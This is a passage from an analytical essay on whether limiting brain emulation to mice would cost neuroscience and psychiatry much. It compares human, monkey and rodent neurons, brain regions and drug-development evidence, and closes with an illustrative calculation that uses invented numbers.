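| Sodium conductance (picosiemens per square micrometre) | 5.9 | 13.4 |
| Share of sodium conductance available at rest | 81% | 63% |
| Voltage at which half the sodium channels are inactivated | −66 mV | −75 mV |
| Fastest rhythm the model neuron could follow | 73 Hz | 38–42 Hz |

The human cells had less than half the sodium conductance of the mouse cells, but a larger share of it was available at rest, which partly made up for the lower density. Multiplying the first two rows gives the available conductance, about 4.8 for the human cell and 8.4 for the mouse cell. A cell with the human channel density and the mouse level of availability would have only about 3.7, over a fifth less than the normal human cell.

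The researchers injected a steady current, some noise and a weak rhythmic input into the model, and checked how closely the timing of the spikes followed the rhythm. With human channels, the spikes followed rhythms of up to 73 cycles per second, compared with about 40 with mouse channels. Given the same steady current, the mouse version also fired less often, at about 9 spikes per second instead of 12 or 13. A rhythm of 60 cycles per second would therefore affect spike timing much less with mouse channels than with human ones.

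The direction of the error is more trustworthy than its size, because the model treated the neuron as a single compartment, without dendrites or the stretch of axon where spikes start. The limit is much higher in real cells of both species. Shapira and colleagues put it at 400 to 600 cycles per second for human cells and 100 to 200 for rat cells.

Using measurements from human neurons does not remove the problem if researchers disagree about those measurements. Membrane capacitance determines how much charge a neuron needs to change its voltage. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* (Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues, 2016) reports a capacitance of about 0.5 microfarads per square centimetre in human cells, roughly half the usual figure for animal cells. In the paper's model of one human neuron, about 100 synapses had to be active together for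 a 50% chance of a spike. When the capacitance was set to 0.9 microfarads per square centimetre, close to the value for mice, the model needed about 170.

Oláh and colleagues repeated the direct measurement on 19 human and 20 rat cells and got 0.99 and 1.09, which do not differ significantly. But when they fitted models to nine individual cells, the human values were again lower, at 0.70 against 1.11. A modeller today would have to choose among these figures, and the choice could change the number of synapses needed as much as using a mouse value would.

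### Conservation or divergence?

Mice and humans have matching cell types and similar wiring between interneurons and pyramidal cells, which is evidence that their circuits are conserved. Signal delays are also equal in human and rat cortex, so human neurons may have changed partly to keep circuit timing the same in a larger brain. If such compensating changes are common, a mouse emulation could be a good guide to how human circuits behave, even though many of its parameter values would be wrong for a human cell.

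Some differences, however, seem to change what a circuit can do. Human neurons follow faster rhythms than rodent neurons, and the expanded interneuron network has no obvious role in preserving an old function. Those who think function is conserved across species can reply that a brain might tolerate large changes in its parts. The worked example shows that a change in channels affects one model neuron, but it doesn't show that the change affects perception or behaviour.

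To settle the disagreement, researchers need to know which differences matter, and longer lists of differences won't show that. A better test would be to build a detailed model of a patch of human cortex twice, once with mouse parameter values and once with human ones, and see which better predicted recordings from patients. The narrow cap would allow this test. If the mouse version did almost as well, the species gap would probably be small for that region and task. If it failed, researchers could replace the mouse values with human ones a few at a time to find which ones caused the failure.

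The comparisons also need better matching. Eyal and colleagues compared cells from adult patients with cells from mice two to three weeks old, so age could explain part of the difference they found. Many other studies compare humans only with mice or rats. As the TAC3 cells showed, such comparisons can't establish whether humans or rodents are the unusual ones.

### What would carry over from the mouse

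Building an emulation requires procedures for turning measurements into a working model, and the parameter values those procedures produce. Work on single cells suggests that the same procedures can work for both species even when the values differ. Eyal and colleagues applied the same recording protocol and equations to human and mouse neurons, and only the fitted numbers changed. Wilbers and colleagues likewise used one kind of channel model for both species. Researchers could therefore learn how to build a human emulation from a mouse one, but they would have to take many of the values from human tissue.

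A human connectome would directly record some of the values an emulation needs, such as the size of the basal dendrites, to which Oláh and colleagues traced much of the difference in dendritic speed. It would not record channel behaviour, so researchers would have to infer that from stained molecules, using rules worked out in mice.

That could go wrong with sodium channels, for example. Wilbers and colleagues point out that the genes for these channels are highly conserved between species, although the channels behave differently. Helper proteins, chemical modifications or differences in how cells process the gene's instructions might be responsible, but nobody knows which. A stain that bound only to the main channel protein could give the same reading in both species, and the software would then assign mouse behaviour to human neurons. The procedure would work in humans only if it also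 measured whatever causes the difference, and researchers who studied only mice might never learn that they needed to measure it.

A mouse emulation could similarly mislead researchers about how much detail larger brains need. If it predicted behaviour well with point neurons, researchers would have good reason to use them for larger brains too, since they take less computing power than detailed model cells. But a point neuron cannot reproduce the "exclusive or" operation that Gidon and colleagues found in human dendrites. If human thought depends on that operation, a simplification that was harmless in the mouse would leave out part of how people think. A detailed model of one region of human cortex, which only the broad cap would forbid, might be enough to reveal the mistake.

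## What would a monkey emulation add?

A monkey's brain resembles ours more than a mouse's does, and researchers can do experiments on monkeys that they could never do on people. Stopping at the mouse would therefore rule out a model that is more like a human brain than a mouse emulation is, and easier to check than a human emulation.

### What monkeys share with us and mice lack

Most of the cortex has six layers. Anatomists call cortex "granular" if it has a distinct fourth layer, which contains many small, tightly packed neurons called granule cells, and "agranular" if it has none. The difference matters most in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which people use to plan, reason and keep information in mind. *The prefrontal cortex*, a comparison of monkeys and humans, reports that most of this region is granular in both humans and rhesus macaques, and that its subdivisions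 largely match between the two species. In rodents, the entire frontal cortex is agranular, according to *The Development of the Mesoprefrontal Dopaminergic System in Health and Disease*.

The neuroscientists Richard Passingham and Steven Wise argue that the granular areas arose in primates. *Lessons from the analysis of nonhuman primates for understanding human aging* cites them for the claim that rodents lack the areas involved in overall planning. If that is right, even a perfect mouse emulation could not show how those areas work.

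Monkey vision is also closer to ours. Macaques have forward-facing eyes and a fovea, the small part of the retina that gives sharp central vision. Mice have panoramic vision and no fovea, and they rely heavily on their noses and whiskers. A primate sees sharply only at the centre of its gaze, so its brain has to keep choosing where to look next, and a mouse emulation would be poorly suited to studying how it chooses.

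Hand control also differs. In macaques and humans, some neurons in the motor cortex connect directly to the spinal neurons that drive the finger muscles, whereas in mice the signal passes through intermediate cells. EARA's *Monkeys are essential in key areas of neuroscience* (2026) mentions that primates, including humans, recover motor skills after a stroke much less well than rodents do. The two differences may be related. A mouse emulation might therefore make a treatment look more effective than it would be in patients.

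The European Animal Research Association (EARA), which campaigns for animal research, also includes social behaviour, emotion, development and ageing in its list of areas that need monkeys. The list summarises The Transmitter's *The neuroscience questions that need nonhuman primates* (2026), for which a journalist interviewed 17 neuroscientists. All of them had worked with primates, so they know the subject well but also have an interest in the answer.

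### Do mice have a prefrontal cortex of their own?

Rats and mice can adapt their behaviour to reach a goal, and damage to the middle of their frontal cortex impairs this ability. *Large-scale coupling of prefrontal activity patterns as a mechanism for cognitive control* concludes that this region supports many of the same mental processes as the primate prefrontal cortex, despite lacking its anatomy. Researchers originally identified the region by its connections with the mediodorsal nucleus, part of a relay station deep in the brain called the thalamus. This nucleus also sends signals to the primate prefrontal cortex.

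Todd Preuss challenged this method in *Do Rats Have Prefrontal Cortex?* (1995). He pointed out that in primates the mediodorsal nucleus also connects to frontal areas outside the granular cortex, so a rat area with the same connection might correspond to one of those areas. Some rat researchers accept much of his conclusion. In *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats*, Kolb and Gibb (2015) call direct equivalences between rat and primate areas "controversial and likely impossible", though they think rodent studies can still inform work on primates.

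The two sides agree on more than this suggests. According to *Primate homologs of mouse cortico-striatal circuits*, researchers increasingly accept that the mouse infralimbic, prelimbic and cingulate areas match areas 25, 32 and 24 in macaques and humans. These primate areas are all wholly or largely agranular, and the remaining dispute is about the granular areas.

The same paper used scans of resting humans, macaques and mice to estimate how much the species share. It measured how activity at each point in the striatum rose and fell with activity in selected parts of the cortex, then looked for points with matching patterns in other species. About 85 per cent of the human striatum had no match in the mouse, but only 31 per cent had no match in the macaque. The nucleus accumbens, which is important for reward, matched well across all three species. The unmatched parts included regions that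 work with the front of the prefrontal cortex.

These percentages probably exaggerate the mouse's shortcomings. The researchers could compare only connections to cortical areas whose equivalents they already knew, so the method could have missed a match for a circuit that ran through a disputed area. Still, the macaque did far better on a similar test.

A non-primate might supply part of what the mouse lacks. Strong two-way links between the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex, which lies further back, are typical of primates. *Frontoparietal connectivity as a product of convergent evolution in rodents and primates* found a similar pattern of activity in grey squirrels but not in rats. Squirrels climb trees and rely on vision, so they may have evolved the pattern independently. Tree shrews, which are close relatives of primates, have a small granular prefrontal cortex, according to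 the same paper. The cap doesn't specify whether emulating either animal would be allowed. Allowing both would reduce the loss if their circuits work like a monkey's.

A different mouse area with a similar function may be enough for researchers who want general principles of how a brain pursues a goal. But to learn what happens to a person when a drug or an injury alters one granular area, they need a model that contains that area.

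### From millions of neurons to billions

In 2007 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published neuron counts for several primates. They dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, then stained samples and counted the nuclei in them. The table compares their figures for marmosets (small South American monkeys) and rhesus macaques with those for mice and humans.

| Species | Neurons in the brain | Multiple of the mouse | Human multiple of this species |
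|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 | 1,200 |
| Marmoset | 630 million | 9 | 140 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 90 | 13 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,200 | 1 |

Emulating monkeys would split the 1,200-fold increase in neurons from mouse to human into three steps of roughly tenfold each. At each step, a team that had emulated a mouse could check whether small errors were adding up and whether rules learned from mouse cells still worked.

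The marmoset would be easier to emulate than the macaque. Its cortex is almost smooth, so a microscope can reach more of it. The marmoset also has a fovea and granular prefrontal areas. But marmosets seldom pick things up between thumb and fingertip, so a study of fine hand control would need the macaque, which has ten times as many neurons.

The narrow cap would forbid less of this than it seems to. Only about 1.7 billion of the macaque's neurons, roughly a quarter of the total, are in its cortex. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. A laboratory could emulate the whole cortex, including the prefrontal areas, unless legislators closed the gap in the rule. It could not connect that cortex to a full striatum, thalamus and cerebellum, which a monkey uses to plan and carry out movements.

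### Models and maps so far

The best-known large model of a monkey's brain covers 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex. Maximilian Schmidt, Sacha van Albada and colleagues published it in 2018. They represented each area by a patch of one square millimetre, with a total of about 4.1 million point neurons and 24 billion synapses. They based the wiring on tracer experiments, in which researchers inject a dye into a living animal's brain and later see which areas it has reached. They filled the gaps with statistical rules, such as that connections thin out with distance.

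Schmidt and colleagues tested the model at rest, with no image as input. After they strengthened the connections between areas, its firing resembled recordings from the macaque's primary visual cortex, and the areas' activity rose and fell together much as it does in brain scans. The result shows that wiring between areas helps shape resting activity, but it doesn't explain much about how a monkey sees. The model also has only about one neuron for every 1,500 in a macaque's brain. Because it is a simulation, neither its size nor its wiring would violate the narrow cap.

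Mapping programmes are further from an emulation than one might infer from this model. Japan's Brain/MINDS programme, which began in 2014 with the marmoset as its main animal, has produced atlases of gene activity and of the long-range connections of the prefrontal cortex. In 2023 a Chinese-led team published an atlas that sorts macaque cortex cells into 264 types. In 2025 researchers in China traced the axons of more than 2,000 individual neurons from the macaque prefrontal cortex to their destinations across the brain.

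Such maps show which cell types exist and where their fibres go, but they are not connectomes. Nobody has a connectome for a monkey.

### Checking the model against a living animal

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that modellers need recordings from living brains both to build an emulation and to test it. Such recordings are hard to get from people, because surgeons implant electrodes in the brain only when the patient might benefit and only where the illness requires it. In a macaque, researchers can choose a brain area, record from it for months, silence it by cooling it or injecting a drug, and see how the animal's behaviour changes.

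Recent work on face recognition would make a good test of a macaque emulation. Macaques have patches of cortex whose cells respond strongly to faces. The Transmitter's *Nonhuman primates* page summarises a finding that these cells initially respond to pictures of any object, then rapidly switch to responding only to faces. Modellers could build an emulation without using the recordings behind that finding, show it the same pictures and check whether its cells switched at the same moment. They could then silence a patch in the emulation to predict what the monkey would fail to recognise, and test the prediction by silencing the same patch in the animal.

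Social behaviour would be a harder test. In another study that The Transmitter summarises, pairs of marmosets worked together for marshmallow fluff, and one acted only after its brain had gathered enough evidence about what its partner was doing. An emulation would need a virtual partner that behaved convincingly.

If emulation stopped at the mouse, researchers could still learn from recordings of living macaques. They would lose the experiments on monkey brains that no living animal permits, such as rewinding a decision or reading every neuron during a single thought. A mouse emulation would already allow such experiments, and a monkey emulation would extend them to brain areas that mice lack.

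Part of a monkey emulation's value would be as preparation for a human one. If a method worked in the mouse and then in the macaque, researchers would have good reason to trust it in a human brain, which they could not check as thoroughly. But the cap also forbids human emulation, so listing this preparation as a separate loss would count the same loss twice.

Apes such as chimpanzees are closer to humans than macaques are, but researchers would have few ways to check whether an emulation of one was right. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, announced in 2013 that it was ending research on chimpanzees. FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026) reports that the last NIH-owned chimpanzees awaiting transfer should begin moving to a sanctuary in early 2027.

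### Where primates have been hardest to replace

The fullest official assessment of what monkeys contribute is National Academies' *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023), which the US Congress requested. Primates make up about half of one per cent of the animals in biomedical research, but the committee found that they had been essential to several major advances. It gave four reasons:

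- researchers could not do vital parts of the work on people;
- cell cultures and computer models could not reproduce the interactions of a whole body;
- other animals lacked the necessary anatomy, physiology or molecules;
- results in primates predicted results in humans well.

The committee's examples include vaccines for polio, Ebola and COVID-19, treatments for HIV and sickle cell disease, and antibodies that help patients keep a transplanted organ. A brain emulation has no immune system or blood, so it would not have helped with any of these. Only one example, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, depends mainly on the brain. Most of what primate research has contributed to medicine therefore doesn't show what would be lost if emulation stopped at the mouse.

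The report is also weaker evidence that monkeys are irreplaceable than it may appear. The committee assumed that primate research can be ethical, did not rank fields by importance, and did not consider whether other animals could take the monkeys' place. Critics reply that monkey research has often failed to produce treatments despite the animals' similarity to humans. Qubit's *Durva videót hoztak nyilvánosságra egy amerikai egyetem állatkísérleteiről* (2026) reports their complaint that decades of monkey research have not led to a licensed HIV vaccine.

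The committee wanted each computer model validated for a defined purpose before anyone relied on it in place of animals. A monkey emulation would have to meet that standard too, and the obvious way to validate it is to compare it with monkeys.

### What happens if there are fewer monkeys?

American agencies have begun to turn away from primate research. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would gradually stop requiring animal tests for new drugs made from monoclonal antibodies. That same month, the NIH announced an office to develop alternatives. In November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told its scientists to stop all monkey studies by the end of the year, which affected about 200 macaques, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC instructs researchers to end all monkey studies by year-end*. The New Republic's *MAHA Is Monkeying Around With Lab Rats* reports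 that in March 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using alternative methods in applications for new drugs.

The NIH may go further. The Economist's *A bipartisan coalition is taking aim at animal research* reports a campaigner's claim that the agency's director promised to work towards ending research on cats, dogs and primates. The NIH did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The largest change at a single centre is at Oregon Health & Science University, which houses about 5,000 primates. In July 2026 its board voted to shrink the colony "substantially", limit breeding and concentrate on alternatives, according to Willamette Week's *OHSU Board Approves Plan to Deemphasize—but Not Eliminate—Medical Center’s Monkey Research* (2026). Some monkey research will continue where the university sees no good alternative. In Europe, the Dutch Senate has ordered a major primate centre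 to shift its funding away from primate experiments by 2030, The Transmitter reports.

So far, though, the number of monkeys in American laboratories has not fallen. Qubit puts it at over 106,000 in 2025, 1.5 per cent more than a year earlier. The campaign group Rise for Animals complains in its November 2026 appeal, *No More Monkey Labs*, that the NIH still funds the work it says it wants to move beyond.

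Academic researchers can face a shortage of monkeys even while the national total rises. According to the National Academies, the national primate centres could not meet two-thirds of requests in 2021 for macaques that had not already been in a study. China had supplied about 60 per cent of American imports before it banned exports. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) notes that China is now building up its own primate research while American centres have flat budgets. The data for a monkey emulation may well come from China.

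A shortage of research monkeys could make emulated monkeys more valuable. In *The Shortage of Non-Human Primates Available for Research Opens a Door*, McFarland (2023) urges governments to treat the shortage as a reason to fund methods that use no animals. A trustworthy monkey emulation would be one such method.

But researchers need living monkeys to make the emulation trustworthy. Jennie Olson, a union leader who represents many workers at Oregon's primate centre, made a similar point about alternatives in general, telling Willamette Week that research needs a genetically diverse colony, including research that might prove the worth of animal-free methods. EARA's *The Transmitter highlights the value of primate research in neuroscience* summarises an article in which the neuroscientists Cory Miller, Anthony Movshon and Doris Tsao argue that human-based neuroscience also depends on work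 with monkeys.

Olson's argument is stronger for the next few decades, because no monkey emulation exists to replace living animals. A laboratory could preserve a few brains now and map them later, when mapping is cheaper, but it could not record from neurons that had died or test a new prediction once the monkey colonies were gone.

How much would be lost under the cap therefore depends on when monkey research declines. If it dwindled before anyone had collected the recordings, a monkey emulation might never be accurate enough to be worth much, and forbidding it would be little loss. If researchers finished and tested the emulation before the colonies closed, the cap would then forbid the only remaining way to experiment on a primate brain.

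## What would psychiatry and neurology lose?

Most kinds of psychiatric drug are old. *Animal Models of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Nestler and Hyman, 2010) traces the targets of all the major classes back to drugs that doctors discovered before 1960 by observing patients. A few drugs since then have had new targets, but most candidates still fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, estimated from clinical trlinks between 2011 and 2020 that 7.3 per cent of psychiatric drugs and 5.9 per cent of neurological drugs entering human trials would eventually win approval. The average for all diseases was 7.9 per cent, so neither field is an extreme case. These figures include new versions of existing drugs, which succeed more often than drugs that work in a new way.

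Most of the failed drugs had looked promising in animals, usually mice or rats. Schons names mental health as a field where running some experiments on an emulation first could save resources. Whether a mouse emulation would be enough depends on why the animal results were misleading. If the experiments were too small or too noisy, an accurate mouse emulation, which the cap would allow, could correct much of the error, but it could not correct errors caused by differences between mice and humans.

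### How to judge a mouse model

Researchers usually judge an animal model of a mental disorder by three criteria. Face validity means that the animal resembles a patient in its behaviour or its brain. Construct validity means that the animal's illness has the same cause as the patient's. Predictive validity means that the animal's response to treatments predicts how people will respond.

Face validity is hard to establish because nobody can tell whether a mouse has delusions or feels guilty. Some genetically altered mice groom themselves until they are injured, which looks like obsessive-compulsive disorder, but an observer can't see what the mouse is thinking. Psychiatric diagnoses are also loose. Nestler and Hyman point out that two people with major depression may have no symptoms in common. One might have a low mood, lose weight, sleep badly, feel agitated and think about suicide. The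 other might take no pleasure in anything, gain weight, sleep too much, move slowly and feel exhausted. A mouse that resembled one of these patients would not resemble the other.

Construct validity is easiest to achieve when a single mutation causes a disorder, as in Fragile X syndrome, because researchers can put the same mutation into a mouse. But most psychiatric disorders involve many genes with small effects, and even a powerful mutation may not always produce the same illness. In one extended family, the same mutation in the DISC1 gene led to schizophrenia in some members and to bipolar disorder or psychotic depression in others. *BAP editorial* (2022) nevertheless finds many examples of researchers who altered one gene in an animal and claimed to have reproduced autism.

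A model can predict drug effects well without meeting either of the other criteria. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* cites the psychologist Paul Willner's standard that a model should distinguish drugs that work in people from those that don't.

The forced swim test, which Roger Porsolt developed in the 1970s, shows that meeting one of these criteria doesn't guarantee meeting the others. An experimenter puts a mouse or rat in a container of water that it can't escape from, and measures how long the animal takes to stop swimming and float. Animals on antidepressants float less. Some researchers concluded that a floating animal was in despair and began using the test as a model of depression.

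The British government asked its advisers whether using the forced swim test was justified. The Animals in Science Committee's *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023) notes published reports that every licensed class of antidepressant reduces floating. But the committee found no evidence linking anything a rodent does in the test to any aspect of human depression. A floating animal may simply be saving energy. The drugs also change rodents' behaviour in the test within 24 hours, whereas most patients wait weeks to feel better. The committee advised against using the test as a model of depression, but thought researchers might still justify using it to screen drugs. In *Letter from Lord Sharpe of Epsom*, the responsible minister accepted the advice and promised to restrict the test further.

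The test's record as a screen is also poor. Of 109 compounds that major drug companies put through it, only about 30 were later studied as antidepressants in people. By one count, the test seemed to predict success correctly for only three of them, and none of the three has won approval for depression. Companies drop drugs for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that all the others were ineffective. But *Evidence-based severity assessment of the forced swim test in the rat* warns that the published evidence in the test's favour may be biased, since negative results are less likely to be published.

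Researchers could put an emulated mouse in a virtual tank and trace the neural activity that makes it stop swimming. They might learn whether it had given up or was saving energy. They would still need evidence from patients to know whether either state was related to depression.

### Where rodents were enough

Some rodent experiments have predicted human responses well. Juckel and Freund (2023), in *Animal Models for Mental Disorders*, recall that researchers first saw the calming effect of lithium, now a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, in guinea pigs. Early tests in mice showed that benzodiazepines such as diazepam caused sedation and prevented seizures.

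The newest sleeping pills also began with rodents. In 1998 two research groups working with rats discovered orexin, a signalling molecule that helps keep animals awake. The following year, researchers found that mice without the orexin gene would suddenly stop moving and collapse, much like people with narcolepsy. Another group traced inherited narcolepsy in dogs to a faulty orexin receptor, and doctors then found that many patients with narcolepsy had lost most of their orexin cells. If too little orexin made people sleepy, blocking it might help people with insomnia. Drugs that block orexin put rats to sleep, and later people, and the FDA approved the first one, suvorexant, in 2014.

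Orexin suited rodent research because the cells that make it lie in the hypothalamus, an ancient brain region that differs much less between mammals than the prefrontal cortex does. Sleep is also easier to recognise in a mouse than guilt is. An accurate mouse emulation with working neuromodulation should predict the effects of drugs that act on systems like orexin well.

Mice played a smaller part in the development of xanomeline-trospium, which the FDA approved for schizophrenia in September 2024. Older antipsychotics block dopamine receptors, whereas xanomeline activates muscarinic receptors, which respond to acetylcholine, another signalling molecule. Drug companies first developed xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease, and in a 1990s trial doctors noticed that patients had fewer hallucinations and delusions. But many had nausea and vomiting, and the companies stopped developing it. Years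 later another company combined it with trospium, which blocks the same receptors but hardly enters the brain, so it prevents many of the side effects without undoing the benefit.

The main clue therefore came from patients, and mice helped to explain it. Researchers bred mice that lacked particular muscarinic receptors and found that xanomeline lost much of its antipsychotic-like effect in mice without the M4 receptor. This suggested that a drug aimed at M4 alone might work with fewer side effects. The drug company AbbVie tested one, emraclidine, and reported in November 2024 that it had done no better than a placebo in two mid-stage trials. The trials may have failed for reasons unrelated to the receptor, such as an unusually strong response to the placebo. Still, an explanation that held in mice was not enough to predict which drug would help patients.

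### Where monkeys gave the opposite answer

The clearest evidence of a species gap in psychiatry comes from areas 25 and 32, which anatomists match with the rodent infralimbic and prelimbic cortex. If the matched areas also had the same functions, a mouse emulation could show how areas 25 and 32 contribute to depression and anxiety.

In rats they appear to control fear in opposite directions. An animal that has learned to expect a shock after a sound gradually loses its fear if the shocks stop. This process, called extinction, is the basis of exposure therapy. Silencing the infralimbic cortex makes rats lose their fear less readily, while silencing the prelimbic cortex makes them show less fear. Brain scans suggest the reverse in people. Depressed patients tend to have too much activity around area 25 and too little around area 32. But a scan can't show whether the unusual activity causes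 the depression or results from it.

In 2017 Wallis, Cardinal and colleagues tested the two areas directly in marmosets (*Opposing roles of primate areas 25 and 32*). The monkeys learned that one tone always came before a loud noise, a second did half the time, and a third never did. The researchers then infused drugs that temporarily silenced one area or the other. With area 25 silenced, the monkeys' heart rates rose less at the threatening tones and they scanned their surroundings less, much as they did after diazepam. With area 32 silenced, they reacted to the safer tones as if those were dangerous too.

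This task differed from the usual rat experiments, which might have explained the conflicting results. The researchers therefore repeated the standard rat procedure as closely as they could, using the sight of a rubber snake instead of a shock. Silencing area 25 made marmosets lose their fear faster, and silencing area 32 made them lose it more slowly, the opposite of the results in rats.

Differences in wiring may explain the reversal. *Chemogenetics identifies separate area 25 brain circuits involved in anhedonia and anxiety* (Wood, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) points out that area 25 connects to parts of the amygdala that increase emotional responses. The infralimbic cortex excites cells that suppress the amygdala's output. An accurate mouse emulation would copy the mouse's wiring, so it could show the wrong direction of effect for people. If a company used it to find a drug that calmed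 mice by stimulating the infralimbic cortex, that drug might make patients more anxious.

Findings in marmosets and rats match better for reward than for fear. *The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and emotion regulation* (Alexander, Wood and Roberts, 2022) reviews experiments in which researchers made area 25 overactive in marmosets. The animals became less excited by signals that food was coming and would not work as hard for it, but once they had food they ate as much as before. Depressed people often show the same pattern. Overactivity in the rat's infralimbic cortex also dulls responses to reward. A mouse emulation might therefore be useful for studying lack of motivation, even if it misled researchers about fear in the same patients.

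A test with ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, shows why that distinction matters. A single injection restored the marmosets' interest in reward one day and seven days later, but not after 21 days. The benefit lasts a similar time in patients. The injection did not reduce the monkeys' heightened anxiety around an unfamiliar person. Wood and colleagues then found that the pathway from area 25 to the nucleus accumbens reduced the anticipation of reward, while a separate pathway from area 25 to the amygdala increased the response to threat.

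Another area that matters in treating depression, area 46, has no known equivalent in rodents, according to Alexander and colleagues. It is part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and doctors often stimulate the left side of that region with magnetic pulses in patients whom drugs have not helped. Wood, Banai Tizkar and colleagues (2025), in *Dysfunction in primate dorsolateral prefrontal area 46 affects motivation and anxiety*, silenced area 46 in marmosets. The animals were willing to tap a touchscreen fewer times for a milkshake and were warier of a stranger, but they liked sugar water as much as before. Only silencing the left side had these effects, which fits the doctors' choice of target. Ketamine infused into area 25 a day earlier prevented the loss of motivation, so the two areas seem to belong to one network.

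These studies are strong evidence that findings in mice can mislead, but not that findings in marmosets reliably apply to people. All of them come from Angela Roberts's group at Cambridge, and some of the tests used only three to six animals. *Comparing the Limbic–Frontal Connectome across the Primate Order* (2026) examined seven primate species and found that one bundle of fibres near area 25 seemed less prominent in New World monkeys, the branch that includes marmosets. Some evidence also suggests that the rodent areas are more like the primate ones than they seem. *The role of the anterior cingulate cortex in anxiety control*, a review from August 2026, describes many connections that rodents share with primates in the wider region. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2021 mouse study in which one set of fibres from the infralimbic cortex seemed to promote fear, as area 25 does in marmosets.

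Under the narrow cap, a laboratory could still build a detailed model of human areas 25, 32 and 46 together with the amygdala and nucleus accumbens, because these make up a small part of the brain. It could then test whether the difference in wiring explains the reversal. It could not run a whole primate brain through the fear experiment and see how the animal behaves.

### The monkeys behind deep brain stimulation

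Defenders of monkey research cite deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease more often than any other treatment in neurology. Patients lose the cells that supply dopamine to the striatum and become slow, stiff and shaky. In 1982 several young drug users in California developed the same symptoms soon after injecting a contaminated synthetic opioid. Doctors identified the contaminant as MPTP, and researchers found that it produced lasting symptoms in monkeys. Rats largely resist it, and mice need high doses and often recover.

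The neurologist Mahlon DeLong and his colleagues recorded from monkeys given MPTP and found too much activity in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. In 1990 they reported that deliberately damaging it relieved the monkeys' symptoms. The French neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid had already found, while operating on patients, that rapid electrical pulses in the thalamus could stop a tremor. In 1993 French researchers showed that similar stimulation worked in the subthalamic nucleus of monkeys, and Benabid's team began using it there in patients.

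A mouse emulation might also have identified the subthalamic nucleus as the target for deep brain stimulation. Monkeys were essential partly because the toxin MPTP works so well in them, but researchers could remove an emulated mouse's dopamine cells without a toxin. Rats that have lost those cells by other means also show abnormal activity in the subthalamic nucleus. Persuading a surgeon to put an electrode there would have been harder, because a monkey with stiff limbs and slow hands is a more convincing stand-in for a patient than a mouse, living or emulated. Deep brain stimulation is therefore good evidence that medicine has needed living monkeys, but weaker evidence that it will need emulated ones.

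### Poor experiments and the wrong species

Results from mice fail to carry over to patients for two main reasons, and a mouse emulation would help with only one of them.

Many experiments are unreliable because they use too few animals or because the person scoring the behaviour knows which ones received the drug. Results of the forced swim test also vary with mouse strain and test conditions. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* cites a proposal to judge animal models by internal validity as well, meaning how well the experimenter has ruled out such outside influences. If researchers gave a drug to one of two identical copies of an emulated mouse, chance differences between animals could no longer hide the drug's effect or be mistaken for one.

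The differences between mice and humans would remain. Researchers have given mice mutations that cause Alzheimer's disease in some families. According to Nestler and Hyman, mice with one of these mutations develop the protein plaques seen in patients, but their memory problems are fairly mild and few of their neurons die. An accurate emulation of such a mouse would also lose few neurons, so it would be of little use for testing a drug meant to prevent neuron loss in patients.

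It is often hard to tell now which of the two problems is to blame. When researchers silence the whole infralimbic cortex, for example, the fibres that promote fear and those that suppress it go quiet together, so the result may depend on which happen to dominate. In an emulation, they could silence each set separately. If one set behaved like area 25, part of the apparent species gap would have come from crude experiments. A mouse emulation would therefore be a good way to measure the species gap, though it couldn't close it.

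An emulation would not correct a badly chosen test. A researcher who mistakes a mouse's floating in the forced swim test for depression would make the same mistake with an emulated mouse, though with more precise measurements.

### What better prediction could be worth

An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems might affect drug development. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 80 would work in people and 920 would not. It can't tell them apart, so it runs a test and takes the drugs that pass into human trials. The test's sensitivity is the share of working drugs that pass, and its specificity is the share of useless drugs that fail.

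| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mouse test | 60% | 70% | 48 | 276 | 15% |
| Noise-free mouse test | 70% | 80% | 56 | 184 | 23% |
| Human emulation | 80% | 90% | 64 | 92 | 41% |

In the ordinary mouse test, 60 per cent of the 80 working drugs pass (48), as do 30 per cent of the 920 useless ones (276). Only 48 of the 324 drugs that go to trial work. The test is better than chance, but most of the drugs that pass are useless because far more useless drugs were tested.

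The noise-free test stands for a perfect mouse emulation, which the cap would permit. It raises the share of passes that are correct from 15 to 23 per cent. Under these assumptions, the company would run 240 trials with the cap instead of 156 without it, and find 56 working drugs instead of 64 (second and third rows).

Nearly all of the improvement in the last column comes from rejecting more useless drugs. If the human emulation had 80 per cent sensitivity but rejected no more useless drugs than the noise-free mouse test, only 26 per cent of the drugs it passed would work. Stopping at the mouse would then lose very little for this purpose.

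Missed drugs are a less visible loss, because a company that rejects a good drug may never learn of its mistake. Standard rodent seizure tests missed levetiracetam, now one of the most widely used epilepsy drugs. Its developers discovered its effect on seizures because they also tried it in mice that have seizures when they hear loud sounds.

The starting figure of 80 in 1,000 is close to the approval rate for drugs that enter human trials. But those drugs have already passed animal tests, so a smaller share of untested compounds would probably work. If only 10 in 1,000 worked, the shares in the last column would fall to about 2, 3 and 7 per cent. The human emulation's share would still be roughly twice that of the noise-free mouse test, but more than nine in ten of the drugs it passed would fail.

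### What a human emulation would still miss

A human emulation might not reach the accuracy in the example. The first one would probably be generic, built from many people's data and without any one person's memories. Before testing an antidepressant on it, researchers would have to make it depressed, and nobody knows exactly how to do that. Construct validity would again be a problem, even in an emulated human brain. Researchers could try raising the activity of area 25, but that would reproduce one suspected cause of some symptoms, and perhaps not the illness that most patients have.

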